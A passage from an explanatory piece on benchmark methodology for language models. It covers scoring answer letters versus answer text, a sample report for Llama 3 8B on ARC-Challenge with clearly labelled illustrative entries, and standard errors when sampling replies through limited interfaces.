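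The total probability on the options is a useful check for letters but not for answer text, where a low total is normal.

A sample of written answers doesn't have to be large. If a tester compares 100 written answers with the letter scores and finds no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 3%. If 20 of 200 disagree, the true rate is probably between 6% and 15%, and the tester should score all the written answers.

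### A model report for one result

The following report applies these practices to Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge. The accuracies come from Gu and colleagues, and the margins are calculated from the number of questions. The entries marked "invented" are there only to illustrate the format.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main result | 79.3% (±2.3, 95% interval), 1,172 test questions |
| Readout | Option letters, highest log-probability after "Answer:" |
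| Scored strings | " A", " B", " C", " D", with the leading space; one token each (" D" is token 423) |
| Prompt | OLMES wording, five fixed solved examples |
| Second readout | Answer text with PMI: 57.1% (±2.8) |
| Probability on the labels | Median 0.97; below 0.50 on 1% of questions (invented) |
| Written answers | 100 checked by hand; 98 match the scored letter (invented) |
| Software | Code version, numerical precision and batch size, with a file of scores for every question |

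The line for software includes precision and batch size because Abbas and colleagues found that they can affect results. With a common 8-bit method, regrouping the questions into different batches changed up to 6.4% of a model's choices, compared with at most 0.6% at 16-bit precision.

Llama 3 8B leads Llama 2 13B by 12.0 points when scored on answer letters, but by only 0.9 points when scored on answer text, which is well within the margin of error. These results support the claim that Llama 3 8B is better at choosing among visible options, but are much weaker support for the claim that it knows more science.

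### When the interface hides log-probabilities

If an interface lists only the 20 most probable tokens, a tester can't score answer text or compute PMI or bits per byte, but can often still score answer letters, even if one is missing from the list. The missing letter can't be more probable than the last token listed, which puts an upper limit on the error. If that token has a probability of 0.0001, leaving out one letter hardly matters.

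Without any probabilities, a tester can ask each question several times and count the answers. Anthropic recommends this for models that reason before they answer, with each question's average as its score. Suppose there are $N$ questions, the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, and the tester samples $K$ replies to each. The standard error of the overall score is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathrm{mean}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]}{K}\right)}$$

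For a test of 400 questions, half with $p_i = 0.9$ and half with $p_i = 0.3$, one reply per question gives a standard error of 2.4 points, and five replies reduce it to 1.7. More replies can't bring it below 1.5, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test.

Sampling measures what users would see, which is often more useful, but it can easily miss unlikely answers. An answer with a 1% chance has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 replies, so early signs of a new ability or a rare harmful choice could go unnoticed. Sampling more replies also doesn't correct a program that misreads them.

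Biderman and colleagues note that independent researchers bear most of the expense of testing through such interfaces, and that the alternative is to trust the developers' own numbers. Developers could ease this problem without opening their interfaces by releasing raw scores, as Abbas and colleagues did for every option under every scoring method they used. Anyone can then apply a different rule to these scores without access to the model.
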